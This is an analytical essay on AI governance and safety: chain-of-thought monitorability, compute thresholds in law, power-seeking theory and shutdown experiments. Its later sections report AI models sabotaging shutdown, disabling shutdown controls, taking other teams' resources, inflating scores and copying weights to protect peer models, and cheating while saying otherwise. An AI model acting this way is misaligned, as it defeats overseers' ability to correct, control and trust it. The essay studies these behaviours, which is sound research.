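Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to use latent reasoning, in which a network feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. Experimental models already do this. Companies have a motive to adopt it, since models could be cheaper and more capable if they didn't have to put every intermediate result into words.

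There are also designs in between. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it writes each token. If it runs them $k$ times, the limit on sequential steps becomes

$$kL\,(T+1).$$

With 100 layers and four loops, the 1,000-step calculation needs at least 2 written tokens instead of 9. With ten loops it needs none. A looped model might still write long chains of thought, but it would need them for fewer tasks.

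Press reports said that Astra was a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its text. Architecture may still have helped Astra solve more without text, since OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes have this effect. As of late 2026, leading models still write out their reasoning on hard problems, but they depend on it less than they did a year earlier. Outsiders can't measure the change properly without knowing the models' designs.

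### What developers have promised

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability fell during a training run, for example, a company might return to an earlier version of the model. Pachocki was among the paper's signatories.

OpenAI now calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning text, and it is looking for methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to obscure it. In the system card, OpenAI also promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the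 limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

Even developers that try to avoid grading chains of thought can do it by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so while training some earlier models, and concluded that the effects were probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

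Davies and Bearman record commitments from the other two companies about access. Google DeepMind says it may let evaluators see raw chains of thought when an assessment calls for them. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to risk, but warns that they could leak. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that every company should publish, including how legible the chain of thought is and how much it helps a monitor. None of the three companies publishes all five, though each measure has been published by at least one company.

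Davies and Bearman see a coordination problem behind this. A company that gives up some performance to keep its models readable may fall behind one that doesn't. Published measurements would let companies check on each other, but OpenAI published its measurements for Astra, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. European rules impose some obligation. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice turns reports on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. This duty to report a decline doesn't require companies to prevent it.

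### Whether it is too fragile to plan around

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* puts the chances "very high" that within a year the chain of thought will no longer serve the purpose developers now rely on it for. AISI's measurements, reported by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also show that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. If better pretraining is the cause, a company could stop the decline only by giving up pretraining improvements it wants very much.

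The most direct reply is that developers can train for readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$, the information that the text adds is

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the prompt alone leaves it a coin toss whether a reply will be safe, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought lets a monitor predict the reply with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, and the text has supplied 0.53. An empty chain of thought supplies nothing, which is the fault that accounted for much of Astra's decline.

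No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't practice satisfying one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less readable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models with undamaged reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at working without text. More fundamentally, the method can strengthen a model's tendency to write informatively, but it doesn't make the model need the text. A monitor could also use a chain of thought to predict exactly what a model will do without learning why.

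A more modest reply is that the safeguard still covers tasks that models can't do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it depends on in ordinary, unrelated text. On this view, evaluators should keep measuring what models can do without writing and rely on the text only for tasks well beyond that level. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats these measurements as essential to any argument that a model is safe because people can read its reasoning. It also suggests training a second model to translate reasoning that has become hard to read.

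The sceptics seem right that nobody should assume this safeguard will last, since it arose from training methods and hardware that developers have good commercial reasons to change. It is still valuable in the meantime. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the 2026 hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the monitoring had been running at the time.

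## Computing power as a regulatory lever that depends on how AI advances

Governments can regulate AI through chips because progress has come from very large training runs on specialised hardware that few companies make. Like readable reasoning, this safeguard was unplanned. The chips that suited deep learning happened to be fairly easy to track.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

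Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which people in the field call compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why compute is different:

- It is detectable. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips, with a power supply and cooling to match.
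- It is excludable. A government can stop someone from getting chips, as the United States has tried to do since 2022 with its export controls on China.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up how fast each one works and calculate how much training they could do.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

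A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a company has 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. To perform $10^{26}$ operations, the chips need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000\times 4\times10^{14}}=10^{7}\text{ seconds},$$

or about 116 days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 17.5 megawatts for nearly four months, and the company supplying the electricity would notice.

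If progress had come from algorithms that ran on office computers, computing power would lack most of the features that make it a useful regulatory lever. Regulators could not detect a training run, because it would look like any other use of a computer. They also could not keep developers from getting suitable machines, which would already be in offices and homes everywhere. Even if only a few companies made the processors, restricting sales would hurt every business that uses a computer. Regulators could still count the operations used in training, but the count would be a poor guide to what a model could do.

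Even on the path AI has actually taken, monitoring the leading developers doesn't cover most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of that total, but use much of their share to serve cloud customers and recommend videos and posts.

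### The thresholds in law

A count of operations suits legislators because companies can work out whether a rule will apply before they train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The developer must then test the model, reduce any Europe-wide risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

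The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the California Assembly, these developers must explain whether and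 how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage, but the law doesn't set standards for managing these risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same pair of tests. The revenue test narrows the compute test rather than replacing it. A company with \$10 billion in revenue is not covered if all its models stay below $10^{26}$ operations, and a start-up that spends billions on a model above that threshold but has no revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties.

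The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over \$100 million to train. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, or training one model on another's output. Distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities with a small fraction of the computing, so a compute test alone could miss the distilled model.

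The choice of $10^{26}$ is itself somewhat path dependent. The number appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and state law still uses it even though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws that New York and Illinois have since passed. Each state that adopts a definition gives companies and other states a reason to keep it.

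*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, warns that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies. It says California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will probably shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. But only the legislature can change them, which makes California's threshold harder to correct than Europe's. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer, but legislators removed that power.

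### How the path moved away from the threshold

A fixed computing threshold can eventually cover too much or too little. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that as computing gets cheaper and investment grows, more companies may exceed the threshold, including some well behind the leaders. Other changes can leave a dangerous model below it.

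One such change is to spend more computing power on running a trained model, which is called inference, and less on training it. Reasoning models made this practical because they often give better answers when they work for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in inference could derail regulation based on training compute, since two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in what they can do.

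A standard approximation puts the cost of training at 6 operations per weight for each token, and the cost of running the model at 2. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes

$$6\times10^{11}\times1.5\times10^{13}=9\times10^{24}$$

operations, just below the European line. If the model then writes a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem, it uses about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. A billion such problems would take $2\times10^{26}$, about 22 times as much as training, and none of this would count towards the threshold.

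Chips still matter under Ord's analysis. If the most dangerous abilities require a lot of computing every time someone uses them, a thief who steals a model's weights still needs many chips to use those abilities. Regulators would then care more about who can run models on a large scale. Running models at that scale is harder to detect than training them, because a company can spread the work over many smaller data centres.

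Developers can also use inference during training, by letting a model work on problems for a long time and then training it to reach the same answers more quickly. Ord thought the effects of this were harder to predict, and that it might even become a form of recursive self-improvement. The laws cover at least part of this computing. California's law counts what is used for reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the European law counts what is used to generate synthetic training data.

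A compute threshold also loses its meaning as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less compute. Epoch AI measures this by combining its capability scores with data on the compute each model needed, and estimating how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Ho and colleagues used this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) and estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

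At that rate, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability after $t$ years falls from $10^{26}$ to $10^{26}/6^{t}$. It reaches $10^{25}$ when

$$t=\frac{\log 10}{\log 6}\approx 1.3\text{ years}.$$

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. By December 2026, a developer could use about an eighth of the computing power to match a model that had only just reached the law's computing threshold when it was signed.

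The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a rate ten times as high, which would cut the 1.3 years to about 7 months. A critic objected that the higher figure depends heavily on models such as Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can match Grok 3 with much less computing, even if it is not much more efficient than the best models of Grok 3's time. The critic suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. A regulator worried about the most capable models would need the rate for whichever of them it considers dangerous.

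Improvements may also help large developers more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make a run of $10^{20}$ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient. If many gains work this way, the sixfold rate describes progress better for companies near the threshold than for a developer with a few dozen chips.

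### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said on X the same day that more efficient training lets models do better with the same computing or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He also clarified that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, which California's law counts, so the models don't fall below the state's threshold simply because that stage was left out.

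SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above $10^{26}$ operations, and Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models. But the National Law Review explains that the law's transparency reports are due when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A more capable Claude model below the threshold would need no such report. The law can therefore apply to the right company without requiring reports on many of the models people worry about.

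Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This qualifies the claim that compute is quantifiable. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't see how much of the chips' time went into training a given model. Unless an inspector can check the company's records, a legal compute threshold depends on the company's own count.

The disclosure is also relevant to where a new threshold should be set. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed cutoff of $10^{25}$ FLOPs, arguing that it was about 100 times below the level associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, the gap is much smaller than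 Sacks supposed, at least for some leading models. His concern about cost still applies, because a lower threshold would also cover more small companies.

### What compute can still do

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with what he wrote about algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company might train its final model with modest computing power after using far more on experiments.

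Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a simple model. If $L$ is the amount of research labour, including work done by AI, and $C$ is the computing available for research, then

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

Doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, doubling computing alone makes it about 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. METR had attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more computing, and that AI's own share falls below half when this is included. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. He concludes that the result favours rules that restrict computing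 for research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. They would then cap the share for capabilities research. The cap would apply to the total computing a company uses for experiments, not to the size of any one training run. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Anthropic has already published its compute allocation as one of three measures of the pace of development. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is harder than counting chips.

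International agreements would have a different problem. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user described Kaplan's figures as "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. Under one of them, Plan A, developers would share algorithmic advances openly, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use those advances dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, sharing them would help secret projects. Another user concluded that a pause could not last as long.

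A third user replied that much depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took $3\times10^{26}$ operations and that methods developed since would reduce this by a factor of three. On those guesses, a secret project would still need $10^{26}$ operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. The reply is right that a figure for most models is a poor guide to the strongest.

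Better algorithms also help companies with the most chips, so new dangers are still likely to appear first on the largest clusters. If the leaders reach an ability with $10^{26}$ operations and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a group limited to $10^{25}$ could reach it 1.3 years later, and one limited to $10^{24}$ about 2.6 years later. On this path, controlling chips gives governments warning and some time to prepare, but it can't permanently keep other groups from reaching the same ability.

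### Testing models or regulating companies

The most direct replacement for a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. For example, to test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, they might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model improves their success. This method works whether the capability came from more chips, better algorithms or longer reasoning.

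A rule based on capability tests can't apply before training starts, because there is no model to test yet. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. California's instructions for revising SB 53 show why compute is hard to replace. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A threshold based on the number of training operations does well on the first two criteria, and better on the third than most alternatives would.

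In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing a model's perplexity in predicting text. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan objected that pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining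 could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Anthropic would instead combine measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models, and would have independent evaluators inside the companies.

Other proposals regulate companies instead of models. One initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of a major developer in addition to the usual $10^{26}$ operations. They include a valuation above \$10 billion, \$1 billion in capital raised for AI, \$500 million in yearly research spending and 500 employees working on AI. A test of capital or research spending would cover a start-up with no revenue, which New York's test would not. It also wouldn't go out of date whenever someone finds a more efficient way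 to train models.

California moved further towards rules for companies in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and use. The recommendations are not law. Covering every company would avoid having to choose a threshold, but regulators would still have to decide which companies to examine closely.

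Company-based rules work best while dangerous models come from large companies. If a small group could build one using an algorithm that needs little computing power, it might have little revenue, few employees and too few chips to attract attention. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

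## Arguments that the risk is the same on every path

Readable reasoning and countable chips are both accidents of the path AI development has taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that no such accident will change the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or what happened along the way.

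### Predicting the end without the route

The book tells a story about how this might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow it. *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, explains that each turn in such a story can be plausible while the whole is very unlikely. If a story has ten turns and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome can still be "more predictable than the pathway", because many paths lead to it.

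A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the tenth move, but he can predict that he will lose. In Page's terms, the claim is that AI development is likewise outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. On this view, the route affects which systems people get, how long they have and who gets hurt along the way, but not what happens once machines are far more capable than people.

Critics object that forecasts normally become less accurate further ahead. Weather forecasts do, but anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January, because the Earth's tilt affects the temperature however the weather varies in between. A forecast of an endpoint is therefore only as good as the reason for thinking that some factor pushes every path in the same direction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers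 little evidence for its conclusion. They run an AI company and have an interest in the matter, but it is fair to ask what that factor is supposed to be for AI.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom had argued informally that most goals give an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe, and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal agent collects the most reward possible.

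Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors. The left door ends the game at once, with outcome A. The right door lets it carry on and settle in whichever of B, C and D it likes. If we draw the four rewards at random in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so

$$P(\text{right door is optimal})=\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

With $n$ outcomes behind the right door, the probability that an optimal agent chooses that door is $n/(n+1)$, or 99.9 per cent for 1,000 outcomes. If the left door is an off switch, most optimal agents will avoid it.

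The proof doesn't need random draws. Any four rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to A in 6 of them and to an outcome behind the right door in the other 18. The same reshuffling works on larger worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves the player with one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. Turner and colleagues showed that for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

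The theorem's result depends on the agent caring about long-run reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no preference for the right door, because each door leads to just one next state. The theorem is thus consistent with Drexler's view that the reason to seek power depends on how far ahead a goal extends.

It also concerns optimal agents, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Developers don't choose rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to agents that are not optimal and can't see everything. The extended result relies on the fact that changing the reward can redirect the agent towards different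 outcomes. It is closer to real training, but it still counts possible goals without establishing which of them training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids counting goals and concedes that what remains is "an incentive, not a prediction".

An incentive to seek power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claims that most agents will pursue it and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with nearly everything Thorstad wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The usefulness of power determines what an agent does only if the agent is almost indifferent to everything else.

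He doubts that training will produce such an agent. He reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, since o3 also gave the right answer when METR asked it about cheating, but cheated anyway. Still, his distinction holds, and the theorem supports only the first of the three claims.

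Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that we can't rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, we can't say whether a bank or a power station would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants to do. Control over everything would give it more power than either, because it includes both. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little about most choices, but more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, very strong systems could behave alike even if weak ones differ a great deal.

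### Tools that turn into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that AI tools, which work out an answer and leave people to act on it, will lose out to agents, which act and learn from the results. Gwern expects tools to be less intelligent as well as less convenient, because even answering a question involves choosing what to look up and when to stop, and a system can learn to make those choices better. If Gwern is right, people are unlikely to build only tools that do short tasks, even though short tasks give an AI little reason to seek power.

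Companies have behaved as he predicted. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone intended this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the same two reasons for expecting goal-directed systems, then looks for weaknesses in the argument.

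An agent can still have a bounded job, however, and the length of the job affects what is worth acquiring. Suppose an agent could spend 5 hours getting hold of extra computers that would double its speed. A job of $T$ hours would then take

$$5+\tfrac{T}{2}$$

hours, which is an improvement only if $T$ is more than 10. For a one-hour job the computers are a waste of time, and for a 1,000-hour job they save 495 hours. So Drexler's reply to Gwern works well for the translation of a page and much less well for running a company. It gets weaker as customers hand over longer jobs, unless developers also limit what an agent may acquire.

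### Competition

Companies might see this danger and impose such limits, but pessimists argue that the companies that don't will outgrow them. If AI systems that act without asking permission start with a tenth of the market, and their business grows 20 per cent faster each year than that of systems that ask, they would have half the market after about 12 years, since $1.2^{12}\approx 9$. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and one careful company can't prevent it. The pressure exists at Anthropic, where human review has become the slowest step in writing code.

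But markets select for what customers pay for and governments allow, which may not include recklessness. If lawsuits, bans and lost customers set the less restricted systems back by the same 20 per cent a year, their advantage disappears. OpenAI, for example, quickly withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

This reply has an important gap, because customers can reject only the faults they notice and have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, as the history of nuclear reactors suggests. Competition will probably produce more capable and more independent systems on almost any path. It seems less likely to produce openly disobedient ones, and it does very little to remove models that behave well only while people are watching.

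### Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. This looked like the self-preservation drive that Omohundro had predicted.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem.

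| Instructions about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than finishing the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

With clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, which is hard to explain if they valued survival for its own sake. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it had been trying to finish its work and often suspected it was facing a puzzle.

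Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, but it did not rule out such a drive. Palisade had already tried to clarify the instructions, and some resistance remained. A rare failure might also not appear in 1,000 runs.

A commenter thought this analysis missed the point, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions outweigh that reasoning for now, the commenter said, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that a model might find useful. One of the researchers replied that a tendency to protect the current task is narrower than a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow tendency was enough to explain the results. The commenter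 saw no real difference, because a model that thought harder would notice that survival helps with nearly every task.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested the narrow tendency more carefully. They gave ten models seven office-like jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each job had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

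Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models the stakes were critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it about 8 per cent of the time if it helped with the job, and about 0.5 per cent if it didn't. In one job, a cloud service was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

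These results partly support the commenter, because usefulness clearly influenced what the models did. But the models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. So two of the leading commercial models did not have this habit despite being developed under fierce competition, at least on short jobs with clear rules.

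Measured risk can also vary with the stage of training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model. Another model judged whether each answer showed reasoning aimed at, for example, evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate of such reasoning was 25.0 per cent after training on example answers and 38.2 per cent after training on preferred answers. It reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

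Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the rise. The exact figures are uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer, cut-off answers could explain some of the fall. Still, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have pushed this model steadily towards self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an earlier study by Perez and colleagues. That study found that more training on human feedback increased models' stated wish to avoid shutdown, so the kind of training may matter as much as the amount.

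Some behaviour fits the theory poorly. In University of California research that Fortune (2026) reported, models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Yang writes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that their methods included inflating scores, tampering and copying weights, and that they often had no explicit incentive to do so. A model with a job to finish usually gains nothing by protecting another. The researchers suggested that models may have picked up the habit from human data, in which people protect one another, and if so, the habit depends on the development path.

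### What would separate the two views

Someone who expects every route to end badly can accept all these results, because today's models may be too weak or too obedient to follow the reasoning to its conclusion. Barnett and colleagues would call this view unfalsifiable, but it does imply a prediction about systems short of superintelligence. If the route stops mattering in the long run, models developed by different routes should become more alike as they become more capable, because they should all seek more power.

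Researchers could test this by training several series of models on different tasks, such as short jobs for one and long, open-ended jobs for another, and comparing them at equal levels of capability. Suppose the first series resists clear shutdown instructions in 1 per cent of runs and the second in 20 per cent. If stronger versions resist in 30 and 35 per cent of runs, that would strongly support the endpoint view. If the rates are 1 and 40 per cent, the route still matters. If both rates fall towards zero, the result would count against the theory.

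The Olmo study includes a very small comparison of this kind. In a version of the model with more than four times as many weights, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent after it. Both figures are about 10.5 points higher than the small model's, as the endpoint view predicts. But reinforcement learning lowered the rate by about 13 points at both sizes, with no sign of a smaller effect in the larger model. Two sizes and 76 scenarios are too few to settle anything, and the comparison is between two stages of one route rather than two separate routes.

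Other tests could distinguish a survival drive from a reaction to the prompt. One design asks a model whether to replace an old program with a new one, casting the model first as the old program and then as the new. If it favours whichever program it is cast as, the quality of the programs can't explain its choice. Researchers could also vary the model's job while keeping survival useful, and see whether resistance appears for every job and continues after the job is done.

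All of this gets harder as models become better at recognising tests. If Tarsney is right that convergence predicts most about agents close to absolute power, the most informative observation would be of such agents, and nobody could make it safely. This is why Yudkowsky puts so much weight on the first critical try. A trend across weaker models can't replace that observation, but if the gap between routes stayed wide through several generations, a common endpoint would be much less plausible.

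## Choosing safety research when the path is uncertain

Safety researchers have to pick their projects before anyone knows which kind of AI will become dangerous, or whether the differences between kinds will matter. They can work on systems built with present methods, look for results that hold for any design, or prepare for a design that hardly exists yet. Even working on a theory meant to cover every design is partly a bet on the path, because the theory may be finished too late for the design people build.

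### Working with present methods

Paul Christiano made an early case for working with present methods in November 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played board games and GPT-2 was more than two years away. He used the term "prosaic" for AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and put the chance that people would build it somewhere above 10 per cent. He thought this was high enough that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

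One reason was that the problem was already concrete. Researchers could write down a reinforcement learner and imagine it becoming superhuman with enough computing power, but nobody knew how to program it to serve people. Christiano gave the example of a learner that runs a business and is rewarded for profit. It might beat human companies by making cheaper goods, but also by influencing governments and extorting rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they could control it.

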